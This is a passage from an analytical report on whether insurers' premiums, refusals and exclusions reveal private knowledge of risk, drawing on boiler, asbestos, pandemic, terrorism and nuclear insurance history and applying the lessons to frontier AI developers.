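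Economists often test whether this happens in practice using a method associated with Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié. They compare customers who look alike to the insurer and check whether those with more cover go on to make more claims. If they do, they may have known that they were riskier, or the cover may have made them careless, which is called moral hazard.

The results are mixed. Sloan, Robinson and Eldred, in *Does Private Information Influence Automobile Insurance Purchase Decisions?*, asked drivers how likely they were to have an accident. Those who gave higher estimates had bought more liability cover and had more accidents, after allowing for factors that insurers use. But Hendren (2013) reports in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* that earlier studies of life insurance and of long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes, did not find the expected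 link between buying more cover and having more losses. One possible reason is that cautious people buy more cover and have fewer losses, which would hide the link even if customers knew a lot about their own risk.

### When a refusal is a sign of hidden knowledge

Hendren suggests instead that the people with the most private knowledge may be missing from the data because insurers refuse to cover them. Between 12% and 23% of Americans aged 65 have health conditions that rule them out of long-term care insurance. Yet on average, fewer than a quarter of the people insurers would refuse enter a nursing home within five years. Their risk is high, but a nursing home stay is far from certain, so it's odd that insurers refuse them instead of charging them more.

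According to Hendren, no price would work. His condition for a market in which nobody can buy any insurance is that, for every applicant who is not already certain of a loss,

p/(1 − p) × u′(w − l)/u′(w) ≤ m/(1 − m)

Here p is the applicant's own probability of a loss, and m is the average probability among all applicants who are at least as risky. The applicant has wealth w and could lose l. The ratio u′(w − l)/u′(w) measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to the applicant after a loss than without one. The left side is therefore the most this applicant would pay for a small amount of cover. The right side is what that cover would cost the insurer if all the riskier applicants bought it too. If the left side never exceeds the right, no contract or menu of contracts can attract buyers and still break even.

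Suppose a sixth company joins the five in the example and is certain to lose $100 million because of an accident that only it has noticed. The average risk jumps to about 22%, and none of the other five would pay $22 million. Smaller policies wouldn't help. The 6% company comes closest to a deal, but the insurer would have to treat it as a 31% risk, the average for that company and the three riskier ones. By the formula, the 6% company would have to pay about seven times a fair price. Because one company's private knowledge can keep the other five from getting insurance, insurers have good reason to ask applicants whether they already know of a likely claim, and to exclude or limit cover for such claims.

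Hendren tested the theory on the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that asks older people to estimate the chance of events such as moving into a nursing home. He used insurers' underwriting guidelines to identify the respondents insurers would refuse. Those respondents' own estimates helped to predict what happened to them, beyond what their visible characteristics predicted. Among people who could buy cover, he found no significant private knowledge once he controlled for the characteristics that insurers use in pricing. Private knowledge alone meant that a market for the people insurers would refuse could exist only if they accepted a markup of 82% for long-term care insurance, 66% for disability insurance and 42% for life insurance. Hendren's summary is that there is one way to be healthy but many ways to be sick, which insurers often cannot observe.

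If insurers refused to cover any frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models), general uncertainty about the risk could explain it, but so could each developer's ability to estimate its own risk much better than an insurer can. The second explanation fits the interviews by Kunreuther and colleagues, in which underwriters tended to refuse when they suspected that they were missing an important fact. But refusing the whole group does not show which developers are dangerous, and some might be quite safe but unable to prove it. Hendren could detect private knowledge because many people had stated their expectations and then either suffered the loss or not. His test can't be repeated on frontier developers because there are too few of them and there have been too few serious accidents.

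### Do premiums and limits contain inside knowledge?

Core studied the question in Canada, where public companies had to disclose their directors' and officers' insurance. Of 246 firms whose financial years ended in 1993 or 1994, 110 had usable premium data. He modelled their premiums using the policy's limit, nine measures of governance, such as the share of outside directors and the voting power of insiders, and six measures of business risk, such as size and past litigation. The model explained about 76% of the variation in the logarithm of premiums. A firm with governance one standard deviation weaker than average paid about 32% more than an otherwise similar firm. About a quarter of that effect came from weaker firms buying higher limits.

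The 32% is probably somewhat too high. Core weighted the nine measures in his index by how well each explained these same premiums, which inflates the index's fit. The bigger problem here is that all nine measures came from published documents, so a patient investor could have collected them without seeing a premium. The result is good evidence that insurers charge for weak governance, but it does not show that their prices contain inside knowledge.

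A second test by Core comes closer to isolating private knowledge. He compared the part of each premium that business risk and the coverage limit did not explain with the chief executive's pay. Where this unexplained part was large, chief executives tended to earn more than their firm's size and performance would predict. Earlier research had linked such excess pay to weak governance. But the unexplained part still reflected the published governance measures. To isolate private knowledge, a researcher would have to remove the effect of those measures too and test whether the remainder predicted later lawsuits.

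Chalmers, Dann and Harford (2002), in *Managerial Opportunism?*, examined the buyer's choice of cover instead. They had confidential data on the amount and cost of insurance at 72 companies that first sold shares to the public between 1992 and 1996. Managers who know that their company's shares are overpriced have reason to expect lawsuits when the price falls, so they might buy more insurance. The companies that bought more cover had significantly worse share returns over the next three years. This is consistent with Rothschild and Stiglitz's theory, which predicts that the limit a buyer chooses will reveal what the buyer knows. But the sample is small, and some types of business may have bought more cover for other reasons and happened to do badly in those years.

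Canadian evidence points the other way. *Is the Demand for Corporate Insurance a Habit?* finds that a company's insurance decisions depend more on what it did the previous year than on anything else. Financial and governance measures had no apparent effect on whether a company bought cover or how much, and the paper found no evidence of opportunism by managers. The two findings are compatible if managers think carefully about cover when a company first lists its shares and mostly renew it afterwards. In that case, outsiders would learn the most from the first policy, so an AI developer's stock market debut would be a good time to examine its cover, if the figures were public.

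Baker and Griffith's interviews support the idea that insurers try to tell firms apart. Every underwriter they spoke to rated companies individually rather than just buying a slice of the whole market. However, Baker and Griffith give reasons to doubt that underwriters succeed. Underwriters also look for different risks than someone worried about AI accidents would. Shareholders tend to sue after a sudden fall in the share price, so underwriters dislike the fast growth that investors look for. An AI developer might pay a high premium mainly because its share price could fall a long way.

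### Why outsiders rarely see the figures

When Core wrote, American securities regulators did not require companies to disclose anything about this insurance, and seven years later Baker and Griffith could not find public data on prices and limits. Insurers also guard their methods. One underwriter said his company knew quite well which factors predicted claims, but that this information was private.

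In a 2006 law review article, Sean Griffith argued that the Securities and Exchange Commission should make companies publish their insurance premiums and policy terms. Baker and Griffith repeat part of that reasoning, which is that no other source shows the yearly cost of a particular company's litigation risk. Core thinks American shareholders would find the premium a useful summary of that risk, and Chalmers and colleagues see their results as a reason to favour disclosure.

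One objection to publishing the figures is that plaintiffs' lawyers would use them too. A published limit of $100 million might help them decide whom to sue and how much to demand. But they already have a rough idea of how much cover companies carry. One estimate cited by Baker and Griffith puts about 96% of securities class action settlements within typical insurance cover, and insurance is often the only source of the money. American federal court rules also generally require defendants to show the other side their relevant insurance policies during a lawsuit. Publication would therefore matter most before anyone sues, when lawyers choose their targets. Companies might respond by buying less cover, which would make their limits a worse guide to what their managers expect.

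Publishing only the premium would keep the limit secret but would be of little use, because a premium of $8 million could be 8% of a $100 million limit or 2% of a $400 million limit. One compromise would be to publish the rate on line (the premium divided by the limit) for the first $10 million of cover, so that outsiders could compare firms without learning how much insurance each had. Some companies might still omit required information. Of the 139 firms in Core's initial sample that bought their own cover, 26 did not disclose the full premium despite the Canadian rules.

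### Firms that do not know their risk, or do not buy

A disclosure rule cannot reveal what the firm itself doesn't know. A duty to disclose may even discourage a firm from looking for problems, because it must report a bad test result to the insurer, which may then raise the premium. A firm that has not run the test can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. Insurers do not always encourage firms to look, either. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. If an insurer does insist on a test, a refusal gives it grounds for suspicion, although outsiders are unlikely to hear about the refusal.

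A firm can also avoid the questions by not buying insurance. In Core's initial sample, 84 of the 246 firms had no directors' and officers' cover. But nearly all American public companies buy it, partly because directors want the protection, so a company without it would stand out. Insurance for harm caused by AI is easier to forgo, and a rich developer can set aside its own money or use a captive, an insurer that it owns. An outsider could not conclude much from a developer's lack of such cover. The developer might have feared an underwriter's questions, or it might have dropped out because the price reflected its rivals' risks, like the 2% company in the example.

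## Refusals, exclusions and inspections before regulation: boilers, electricity, asbestos and later cases

Outsiders rarely see what an insurer charges a particular firm. For several earlier technologies, though, they could see which risks insurers refused, excluded or covered only after an inspection, and, decades later, how much harm the technology had done. Comparing insurers' decisions with the later harm gives a rough test of whether insurers knew anything useful. Each comparison needs four facts: what insurers knew at the time, what they did, when laws addressed the risk, and whether the harm proved real.

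### Boilers and electricity

In 1880, boiler explosions killed 259 people in the United States and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The figures came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which recorded explosions by industry. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the year's 170 explosions.

Boiler insurance began in England. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but did not pay for losses. Another English company added insurance to the inspections in 1859, and the Hartford company brought the combination to the United States in 1866, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. The reinsurer Munich Re traces the American idea to a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club. Its members reasoned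 that inspections would make boilers safer, while insurance would give owners a reason to have them inspected and guarantee the quality of the work. An insurer that passed a bad boiler would have to pay if it exploded. Trout and colleagues now make the same argument for insuring AI systems.

Inspection was the insurers' largest expense, taking up about half of premium income when Fitch wrote, around 1916. In the ten years to 1915, by the count he reprints, inspectors found 1,685,920 defects and classed 184,240 of them, or 11%, as dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 17,843 cases of internal corrosion, 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. An owner would hardly have missed the lack of a gauge, but may well not have known about corrosion inside the boiler. Inspections therefore gave insurers information that policyholders sometimes lacked.

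Premiums reflected much less of this information. The Hartford company first charged between 1% and 1.5% of the amount insured per year, depending on steam pressure. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover at 80 pounds of pressure paid $40. By the early 1880s pressure affected the rate much less, and by 1913 the average rate had fallen below 1%. About half the premium went to inspections, so expected claims must have been less than 0.5% of the amount insured. An outsider who treated the whole rate as the expected loss would have overestimated that loss more than twofold.

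Fitch thought inspections prevented explosions. He reported that inspecting boilers lowered the loss ratio, and that saving on inspections risked raising it by more than the saving. But he was writing about his own trade, and the national figures are inconclusive. The boiler manual *Steam* gives 198 recorded explosions for 1887, against 170 in 1880, and puts the average for the decade at about the same level. The number of boilers was probably growing fast, so the risk per boiler may have fallen. The totals also include boilers that no insurer had inspected.

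Most railway locomotives had no insurance, so they offer a partial comparison. Their safety record was very bad until a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, began requiring its approval of their design, construction and inspection. Explosions then fell noticeably, although Fitch had only a year or two of figures. Inspection may have helped regardless of who ordered it.

The government sometimes acted before insurers did. Congress passed safety laws for steamboat boilers in 1838 and 1852, well before the Hartford company existed. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboats on the western rivers, finds that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, but the 1838 law did not. It also finds that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and suggests that federal research may have contributed more to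 this than the rules did.

Insurers wrote standards for boilers on land long before most of the law existed. A timeline from the National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, dates the Hartford company's standards to 1888 and their adoption by the boiler manufacturers' association to 1889. In 1905 an explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured more than 100. Within a few years, the state legislature endorsed a short set of boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then produced a full code, dated 1914 and published in 1915, with an insurance engineer on the committee. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers objected to the limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules.

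Similarly, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, as Trout and colleagues note. The laboratory tests products against written standards, and manufacturers can put its mark on products that pass. Anyone can look for the mark, including people who will never see an insurance policy. Estimating how many fires the standards prevented would require fire rates for similar buildings with and without approved equipment.

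People already knew that boilers exploded and that bad wiring caused fires. Insurers found out which boilers and which products were dangerous, which is closer to what an outsider would want to know about individual AI developers. They could do this because inspectors knew what a dangerous boiler looked like. Fitch was far less confident about predicting the largest disasters, which he compared to predicting earthquakes, and he thought the wisest course was to inspect as well as possible.

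### Asbestos

Life insurers acted on much thinner evidence with asbestos. The statistician Frederick Hoffman reviewed that evidence in *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades* (1918), a report for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. He wrote that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined to insure asbestos workers because of the "assumed health-injurious conditions of the industry".

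The word "assumed" was accurate, because the insurer Prudential had recorded only 13 deaths among asbestos workers between 1907 and 1914, three of them from tuberculosis of the lungs, and Hoffman called the figures insufficient for definite conclusions. The best other evidence came from a British factory inspector. At one factory that wove asbestos, five people with wasting lung disease had died in five years, out of a staff of fewer than 40. That is more than 25 deaths per 1,000 workers a year, compared with about 1.6 per 1,000 among men in England and Wales. But the factory was not typical, because the inspector had gone there after official death records pointed to a problem.

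The insurers were right that asbestos work was dangerous, but they only partly understood why. Hoffman thought asbestos dust made people more likely to get tuberculosis. By the 1970s, US government scientists had much stronger evidence of a different danger, cancer. In *Mortality Patterns, 1940-1975 Among Workers Employed in an Asbestos Textile*, Robinson, Lemen and Wagoner note that every commercial form of asbestos tested had caused cancer in laboratory animals and that workplace exposure was associated with high rates of cancer of the airways and lungs. Britain regulated asbestos dust in factories in 1931, and the United States set general workplace limits only in the early 1970s.

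An attentive reader in 1918 could therefore have learned something from the refusals, which Hoffman had published in a government report. But the refusals could not show how strong the evidence was, because life insurers treated flint workers in much the same way on far better evidence. According to the same report, all American life insurers considered flint workers uninsurable. In one English district, wasting lung disease accounted for 78% of deaths among flint knappers, compared with 11% among men generally. Refusing asbestos workers also cost insurers little because the American industry was small, so a suspicion may have been enough.

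Liability insurers did much worse. They kept covering companies that made and used asbestos, generally didn't exclude it until the 1980s, and paid tens of billions of dollars in claims. Life insurers had an obvious reason to study how long asbestos workers lived, but liability insurers lost money only if workers could sue the manufacturer and win, which became common in the United States in the 1970s. Life insurers' refusals therefore gave a better warning than the behaviour of liability insurers, who stood to lose far more.

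### The virus exclusion

In July 2006 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for American insurers, announced a new exclusion for commercial property insurance. It removed cover for loss caused by any virus or bacterium that can make people ill, including lost business income as well as damage to buildings. ISO gave its reasons in *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006), which mentions avian flu and SARS, the respiratory disease that had spread internationally in 2003, and warns that a pandemic could lead policyholders to claim for losses that insurers had never meant to cover. A second drafting organisation had filed a similar exclusion by November, and one of its developers told Claims Journal (2006) that property policies "were never intended" to pay for losses from organisms that cause disease.

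ISO filed its exclusion more than 13 years before Covid-19 closed businesses across the country. Most insurers adopted this or similar wording, though they didn't have to. A survey by the association of US insurance regulators, NAIC (2020), found that 83% of nearly 8 million policies covering lost business income excluded viruses, disease or pandemics, which left roughly 1.4 million without such an exclusion.

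At first the virus exclusion seemed to decide many of the lawsuits. By late October 2020, insurers had won 24 of 29 early rulings on their requests to dismiss a case when the policy had a virus exclusion, but only 7 of 16 when it did not, according to Tom Baker's *Virus exclusions* (2020). The difference mattered less as more courts ruled. By early 2022, insurers had won more than 95% of 598 federal rulings and more than 78% of 194 state rulings (Claims Journal, 2022). They won mostly because courts found that the virus had not caused "direct physical loss or damage" to property, or because of virus exclusions. Since 98% of the policies in the regulators' survey required physical loss, insurers might have won many of these cases without the 2006 exclusion.

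The exclusion came well before the harm, but it is poor evidence that insurers had private knowledge of the risk. ISO cited diseases that had been in the news and gave no estimate of how likely a pandemic was. It said it was worried that courts might read the existing pollution exclusion too narrowly. The notice was still useful, because anyone who read it in 2006 could have learned that a pandemic would leave most businesses without insurance for lost income, but few business owners seem to have noticed.

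### Terrorism before and after 2001

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers covered terrorism at no extra charge, even though they had some warning of the risk. Trout notes that they had reacted little to earlier attacks, in the United States and elsewhere, that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. British insurers had already pulled back from terrorism cover after bombings in London, and in 1993 the UK set up a government-backed pool to provide it.

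Insurers paid $32.5 billion for the 2001 attacks, less than half of the total damage of about $80 billion. Trout and colleagues say the collapse of terrorism cover that followed froze construction and grounded aviation. Congress created a federal backstop in 2002. A market for terrorism models has since developed, and Trout finds evidence that insurers now charge some sectors more than others. Underwriters reportedly consider the models very uncertain but better than nothing.

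Before the attacks, insurers had hardly priced terrorism risk, and the absence of a charge did not reflect a careful estimate that the risk was near zero. An outsider who took it as a judgment that terrorism was unlikely would have been badly misled. Silent cover for AI losses could mislead people in the same way.

### Exclusions for harms nobody has confirmed

Some liability policies exclude injury from electromagnetic fields, such as those around power lines and phone masts. Others exclude carbon nanotubes, tiny fibres that worried some insurers in the late 2000s because certain kinds resemble asbestos in shape. Neither has led to claims on a scale close to that of asbestos. The concern about electromagnetic fields was probably a false alarm, since decades of ordinary exposure have shown no clear effect. Nanotubes are harder to judge because asbestos diseases often appear 20 to 50 years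 after exposure, and a similar harm from nanotubes might not show up in claims yet.

### Hits, misses and the missing denominator

In the table, a hit means insurers refused a risk, excluded it or insisted on inspections before most of the relevant law existed, and the harm proved real. A miss means they covered the risk without pricing it properly and then paid heavily.

| Case | What insurers knew | What they did | When the law acted | Was the harm real? | Mark |
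|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers on land | Explosions were common | Inspected from 1866; wrote standards in 1888 | State rules in the 1900s; engineers' code in 1914–15 | Yes | Hit |
| Electricity | Wiring caused fires | Founded a testing laboratory in 1894 | Local rules at various dates | Yes | Hit |
| Asbestos, life insurance | Strong suspicion, few deaths on record | Generally declined workers by 1918 | UK 1931; US early 1970s | Yes | Hit |
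| Asbestos, liability insurance | Growing medical evidence | Mostly kept covering companies until the 1980s | As above | Yes | Miss |
| Viruses, US property insurance | SARS and avian flu were in the news | Excluded them from 2006 | Closure orders in 2020 | Yes | Hit |
| Terrorism, US | Earlier, smaller attacks | Covered it at no extra charge until 2001 | Federal backstop in 2002 | Yes | Miss |
| Electromagnetic fields | Disputed studies | Excluded them in some policies | Exposure limits at various dates | Not shown at ordinary exposure | Probable false alarm |
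| Carbon nanotubes | Resemblance to asbestos fibres | Excluded them in some policies | Mostly under general chemical and workplace rules | Not yet known | Unresolved |

These cases don't show that insurers are usually right, even though four were hits and only one was probably a false alarm. People remember the asbestos refusals because asbestos turned out to be deadly. If life insurers also refused to insure workers in a safe trade, hardly anyone would have had a reason to write about it.

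The missing cases matter because a refusal is weak evidence of danger if insurers also refuse many harmless trades. Suppose that one suspect trade in ten is dangerous, and that life insurers refuse 80% of the dangerous trades. If they also refuse 40% of the harmless ones, a refusal raises the chance that a trade is dangerous from 10% to 18%. If they refuse only 4% of the harmless ones, it raises the chance to 69%. The same arithmetic applies to exclusions, but the famous cases don't show how often insurers refuse or exclude harmless risks. A researcher could estimate that rate for exclusions by taking every new one that insurers filed in, say, the 1980s and checking it against later medical and claims records.

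Even a complete list would contain exclusions that have little to do with how likely the harm is. ISO wrote in a 2006 notice that it had filed a liability exclusion for silica dust "in recent years". Hoffman had described in 1918 what flint dust, which is mostly silica, did to workers' lungs, so insurers cannot have discovered the danger in the 2000s. A more plausible motive, which ISO gives in the notice, is that a specific exclusion can reduce disputes and lawsuits over what a policy covers.

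Insurers may also exclude a risk because its losses are correlated. A pandemic can close businesses everywhere at once, so an insurer might exclude it even if it thinks one is very unlikely in any given year. Insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after 2001 partly for this reason, having just seen how many policies a single attack could trigger. An insurer might exclude AI because it expects frequent harm, because it expects lawsuits over unclear wording, or because one rare fault could hit thousands of customers. Each reason would matter to someone judging AI risk, but the exclusion alone does not show which one applies.

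### Risks on the list and risks nobody imagined

Trout finds that insurers price catastrophic risks reasonably well if they have recognised them, even when the probability is very uncertain, but fail badly with risks they never considered. He counts serious nuclear accidents and large cyber attacks among the recognised risks, and the scale of the September 11 attacks among those insurers never considered.

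Trout's best evidence is that life insurers fared fairly well during Covid-19, while insurers covering lost business income took heavy losses. Life insurers had long modelled pandemics, and European rules require them to hold capital for one. Trout attributes the business-income losses largely to insurers' failure to foresee long lockdowns, and partly to unclear policies that courts interpreted against the insurers. Asbestos fits this pattern, because life insurers were watching for deaths among workers while liability insurers kept selling cover to the workers' employers.

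The virus exclusion fits Trout's account less well. ISO named pandemics in 2006 and wrote an exclusion that applied to lost income and to closures ordered by the authorities, so American property insurers had almost certainly considered the risk. American courts also did not usually rule against them. The account works better for Britain, where the Supreme Court sided largely with policyholders in January 2021. Still, ISO's drafters seem not to have foreseen how a pandemic would cause most of the losses. Their notice discusses contaminated milk and the cost of cleaning buildings, but does not mention governments closing most businesses for months.

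Terrorism raises the same difficulty. American insurers knew that terrorists bombed buildings, and some had paid for the damage, but they had not considered an attack that cost tens of billions of dollars. Whether that counts as a recognised risk depends on whether the item on the list is "terrorism" or "an attack on that scale", and anyone who already knows how insurers did may choose the wording to fit. To test the rule fairly, someone would have to write down, before the disaster, which risks insurers had recognised and how large they thought the losses could be.

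Insurers can also cover a recognised risk profitably without pricing it accurately or estimating the worst case well. Fitch knew that a boiler disaster could exceed anything in the insurers' records and did not think anyone could predict when it would come. Limits on cover kept the companies' losses manageable, and for years they insured the average boiler for only about $5,000. Trout adds that when insurers missed a danger, governments and other businesses had usually missed it too. If so, insurers' silence about an unfamiliar kind of AI accident is little reassurance, because they may not have thought of it either.

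## Nuclear power: the accident rate implied by insurance premiums

Researchers have used nuclear insurance premiums to calculate how often insurers seemed to expect a serious accident. According to Trout, a 1981 study found that premiums implied about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The US government's 1975 Rasmussen report had estimated one in 20,000. Trout calls the difference two orders of magnitude, though it is a factor of 50. He counts the result as a success for insurers, citing a 1992 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as showing that their figure was more accurate. If he is right, anyone who had studied the premiums would have had a better estimate than the government's.

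### How insurers' reluctance shaped the industry

American companies could not own reactors until Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A 1946 law barred private companies from owning nuclear fuel, although Trout dates private licensing to that year. Even after 1954, electricity companies mostly stayed out of nuclear power because a single accident could bankrupt them and they could not buy enough insurance.

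Insurers responded by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), in which many companies each take a share of every policy. A representative of the pool, interviewed in WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), dates its founding to 1956. Even together, private insurers offered only $60 million of liability cover per plant. Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the law was meant to make sure there would be money for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment. It capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, with the government promising up to $500 million on top of the private cover.

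Private cover had grown to only $125 million by 1975, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (2005). Congress then began to replace the government's promise with one from the industry, under which every reactor owner would pay up to $5 million after a serious accident at any plant. That payment can now reach $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion for the 95 reactors in the scheme, according to the NRC. If an accident used up this money too, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

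Insurers still determine how much private cover a plant must carry, because the law requires the most that private insurers offer "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC: Increase in Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*. The American Nuclear Society gives the current amount as $500 million. Adjusted for inflation, that is no more than the $60 million of 1957, although Trout reports that the business has been profitable. The pool's members now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which he takes as a sign of growing confidence. But the limit is a poor guide to how dangerous insurers think the plants are, since owners whose liability is capped have little reason to ask for more cover.

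### Where the figure of one in 400 comes from

*Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) examined for the NRC whether electricity companies could insure each other against the cost of dismantling a reactor after an accident. To estimate what that would cost, the researchers needed the probability of an accident bad enough to close a reactor for good. The study was not meant to test whether insurers knew more than the government.

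They looked at four existing insurance programmes. ANI sold liability cover for harm to outsiders and property cover for the plants themselves. Two mutuals owned by electricity companies, Nuclear Mutual and Nuclear Electric, covered property damage and the cost of buying replacement power. For each programme, they calculated

P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

where P is the yearly probability of a very large loss at one reactor, R is the annual premium, and F is the share of all losses that comes from very large ones. N is the share of the premium that goes on expenses, S is what the insurer pays for a very large loss, and A adjusts for everything else, such as risk load, refunds and interest earned on premiums.

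ANI's average liability premium was $380,000, of which 30% went to expenses, and large accidents accounted for 99% of losses. Chernick and colleagues assumed that a large accident could cost anything from $25 million to the policy limit of $160 million. If all amounts in that range were equally likely, the average would be $92.5 million. Before the adjustment A, the implied rate of large accidents is therefore $380,000 × 0.99 × 0.7 / $92.5 million, or about one in 350 per year.

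| Programme | Annual premium per reactor | Payment for a very large loss | Implied yearly chance, unadjusted | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANI liability | $0.27–0.75 million | $73–93 million | 1 in 492 to 1 in 277 | 1 in 571 to 1 in 219 |
| ANI property | $1.0–1.75 million | $300 million | 1 in 571 to 1 in 327 | 1 in 622 to 1 in 307 |
| Nuclear Mutual | $1.38 million | $375 million | 1 in 426 | 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 277 |
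| Nuclear Electric | $1.51 million | $156 million | 1 in 187 | 1 in 757 to 1 in 64 |

The ranges for the two mutuals are wide because these insurers could demand more money from their members after an accident, so a low premium might only mean that a mutual planned to collect more later. Chernick and colleagues relied mainly on the two ANI programmes and settled on a rate of about one in 400, with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200.

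The Rasmussen report's figure of one in 20,000 was the chance that a reactor's core would melt, which is a slightly different event from this one. An accident could use up a plant's property cover without melting the core. The report also estimated that most core melts would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property, so many would have cost ANI's liability insurers little.

### Premiums set after Three Mile Island

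In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The 1981 study used premiums for 1981, which insurers had set in 1980, when they already knew about the accident and were paying for it. The property loss was the full $300 million, and ANI had paid about $28 million in liability claims and set aside another $50 million.

Three Mile Island also affected the other numbers in the formula. Chernick and colleagues divided the loss at Three Mile Island by all property losses to date to estimate that very large losses made up 75% of ANI's property losses. They also set the low end of a large liability loss at $25 million based on the accident's cost. Since their result was calculated after the accident and partly from it, the accident does not independently confirm it.

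An accident could also raise the pool's premiums through its own pricing rules. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial paper from the pool's early years, gives a formula for adjusting the property rate:

new rate as a share of the standard rate = (Aₙ + Aₑ × Z + Eₑ × (1 − Z)) / Eₜ

Aₙ and Aₑ are actual ordinary and large losses as shares of premiums. Eₑ and Eₜ are the expected shares for large losses and for all losses. Z, between 0 and 1, is the weight the pool gives to its own experience of large losses. Suppose the pool expects ordinary losses of 50% of premiums and large losses of 20%, sets Z at 0.2, and has had ordinary losses of 25% and no large ones. It charges 59% of the standard rate. If one accident then brings large losses to 300% of premiums, it charges 144%. The rate more than doubles without any new study of reactor safety. If the pool still used such a rule in 1980, part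 of the 1981 premium was an automatic response to the accident.

In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, calculated an accident probability of one in 1,700 from the pool's price for the last $1 million of liability cover. He assumed that 42% of the price went on expenses, which implies a price of about $1,000 a year. His estimate predates both Three Mile Island and the final Rasmussen report, and is about 12 times the Rasmussen figure. Chernick and colleagues doubted his method because plant owners had to buy all the cover available, so it hardly mattered how the pool divided the total price between the first million and the last.

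*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* also concludes that private insurers' implicit estimates were more accurate than the government's. It adds that the existing arrangements were based on the opposite assumption, that insurers would overestimate the risk. But it compares the estimates with only one accident.

### Knowledge or risk load

Chernick and colleagues assumed that the premiums contained no risk load beyond any already included in the 30% for expenses. They had some grounds for this. The worst accident would have cost ANI $460 million, and foreign reinsurers would have paid half of that. The other half was about 4% of the 1980 profits of the American insurers for which they had figures. In their annual reports for 1979, insurers barely mentioned Three Mile Island and often wrote more about particular hurricanes. Still, Chernick and colleagues considered the size of any risk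 load "presently imponderable".

Under this assumption, the premium is only about 1.4 times the expected loss, far below the multiples of roughly five to ten on the first cyber catastrophe bonds. If the nuclear premium were five times the expected loss, the implied accident rate would fall from one in 400 to one in 1,400, and at ten times it would fall to one in 2,800. A rate of one in 20,000 would require a premium about 70 times the expected loss, which seems too much for a risk load alone to explain.

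The implied rate would be about a third lower still if insurers and plant owners had counted on refunds. ANI returned part of the liability premium after ten years if losses were low. Chernick and colleagues gave these refunds little weight because, at a rate of one major accident per 500 reactor-years, the industry had only an 8% chance of going ten years without one. But the next ten years passed without a major accident at an American plant.

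Chernick and colleagues list four possible reasons why their figure differs from the Rasmussen report's: the report may have been biased, it may have counted different events, the insurers may have used other information, or the formula may have left something out. Only the third would mean that the premiums reflected private knowledge, and the study has no evidence favouring it over the others.

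### What happened afterwards

By February 1981, American light water reactors, the standard type, had operated for 517 reactor-years and had one accident that permanently closed a reactor. Among larger reactors, the rate was one in 416 reactor-years. This is very close to the rate of one in 400 implied by insurance premiums, but the same accident had influenced both figures.

American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 more reactor-years without another core-damage accident. The table shows how well three constant accident rates fit the record before and after the study.

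| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one accident in the first 517 reactor-years | Chance of none in the next 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 (1981 premiums) | 73% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,700 (Denenberg) | 26% | 7% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Rasmussen report) | 2.6% | 80% |

Three Mile Island was a surprise given the Rasmussen figure, but a constant rate of one accident in 400 reactor-years would have led to about 11 more accidents. Over the whole period, the American record is one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. This is one-twelfth of the rate implied by the 1981 premiums and four times the Rasmussen report's best estimate. It falls within the report's 90% range of one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. Denenberg's figure is within a factor of three of the actual rate.

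Both figures could have been reasonable for their time if reactors became much safer after 1979. Operators and regulators did make many changes, and the 1992 NRC study examined how the probability of core damage had changed. The 1981 premiums covered only that year, and Trout's claim may hold for the reactors of that time. But the later record does not show that insurers generally estimated the risk better than the government.

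The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one core per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting accidents instead of cores gives about one per 7,000. Both figures leave out several smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, and both combine very different reactor designs.

### Using premiums to value the liability cap

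Researchers have also used the premium for the first layer of cover to help estimate losses that nobody insures. Because the Price-Anderson Act caps liability, plant owners don't have to insure against damage above the cap, which is in effect a subsidy. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated its value from the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's probability of a worst-case accident. From these two points, they estimated how likely each amount of damage was and calculated the expected damage above the cap. The subsidy came to $60 million per reactor-year under the original $560 million cap, and $21 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

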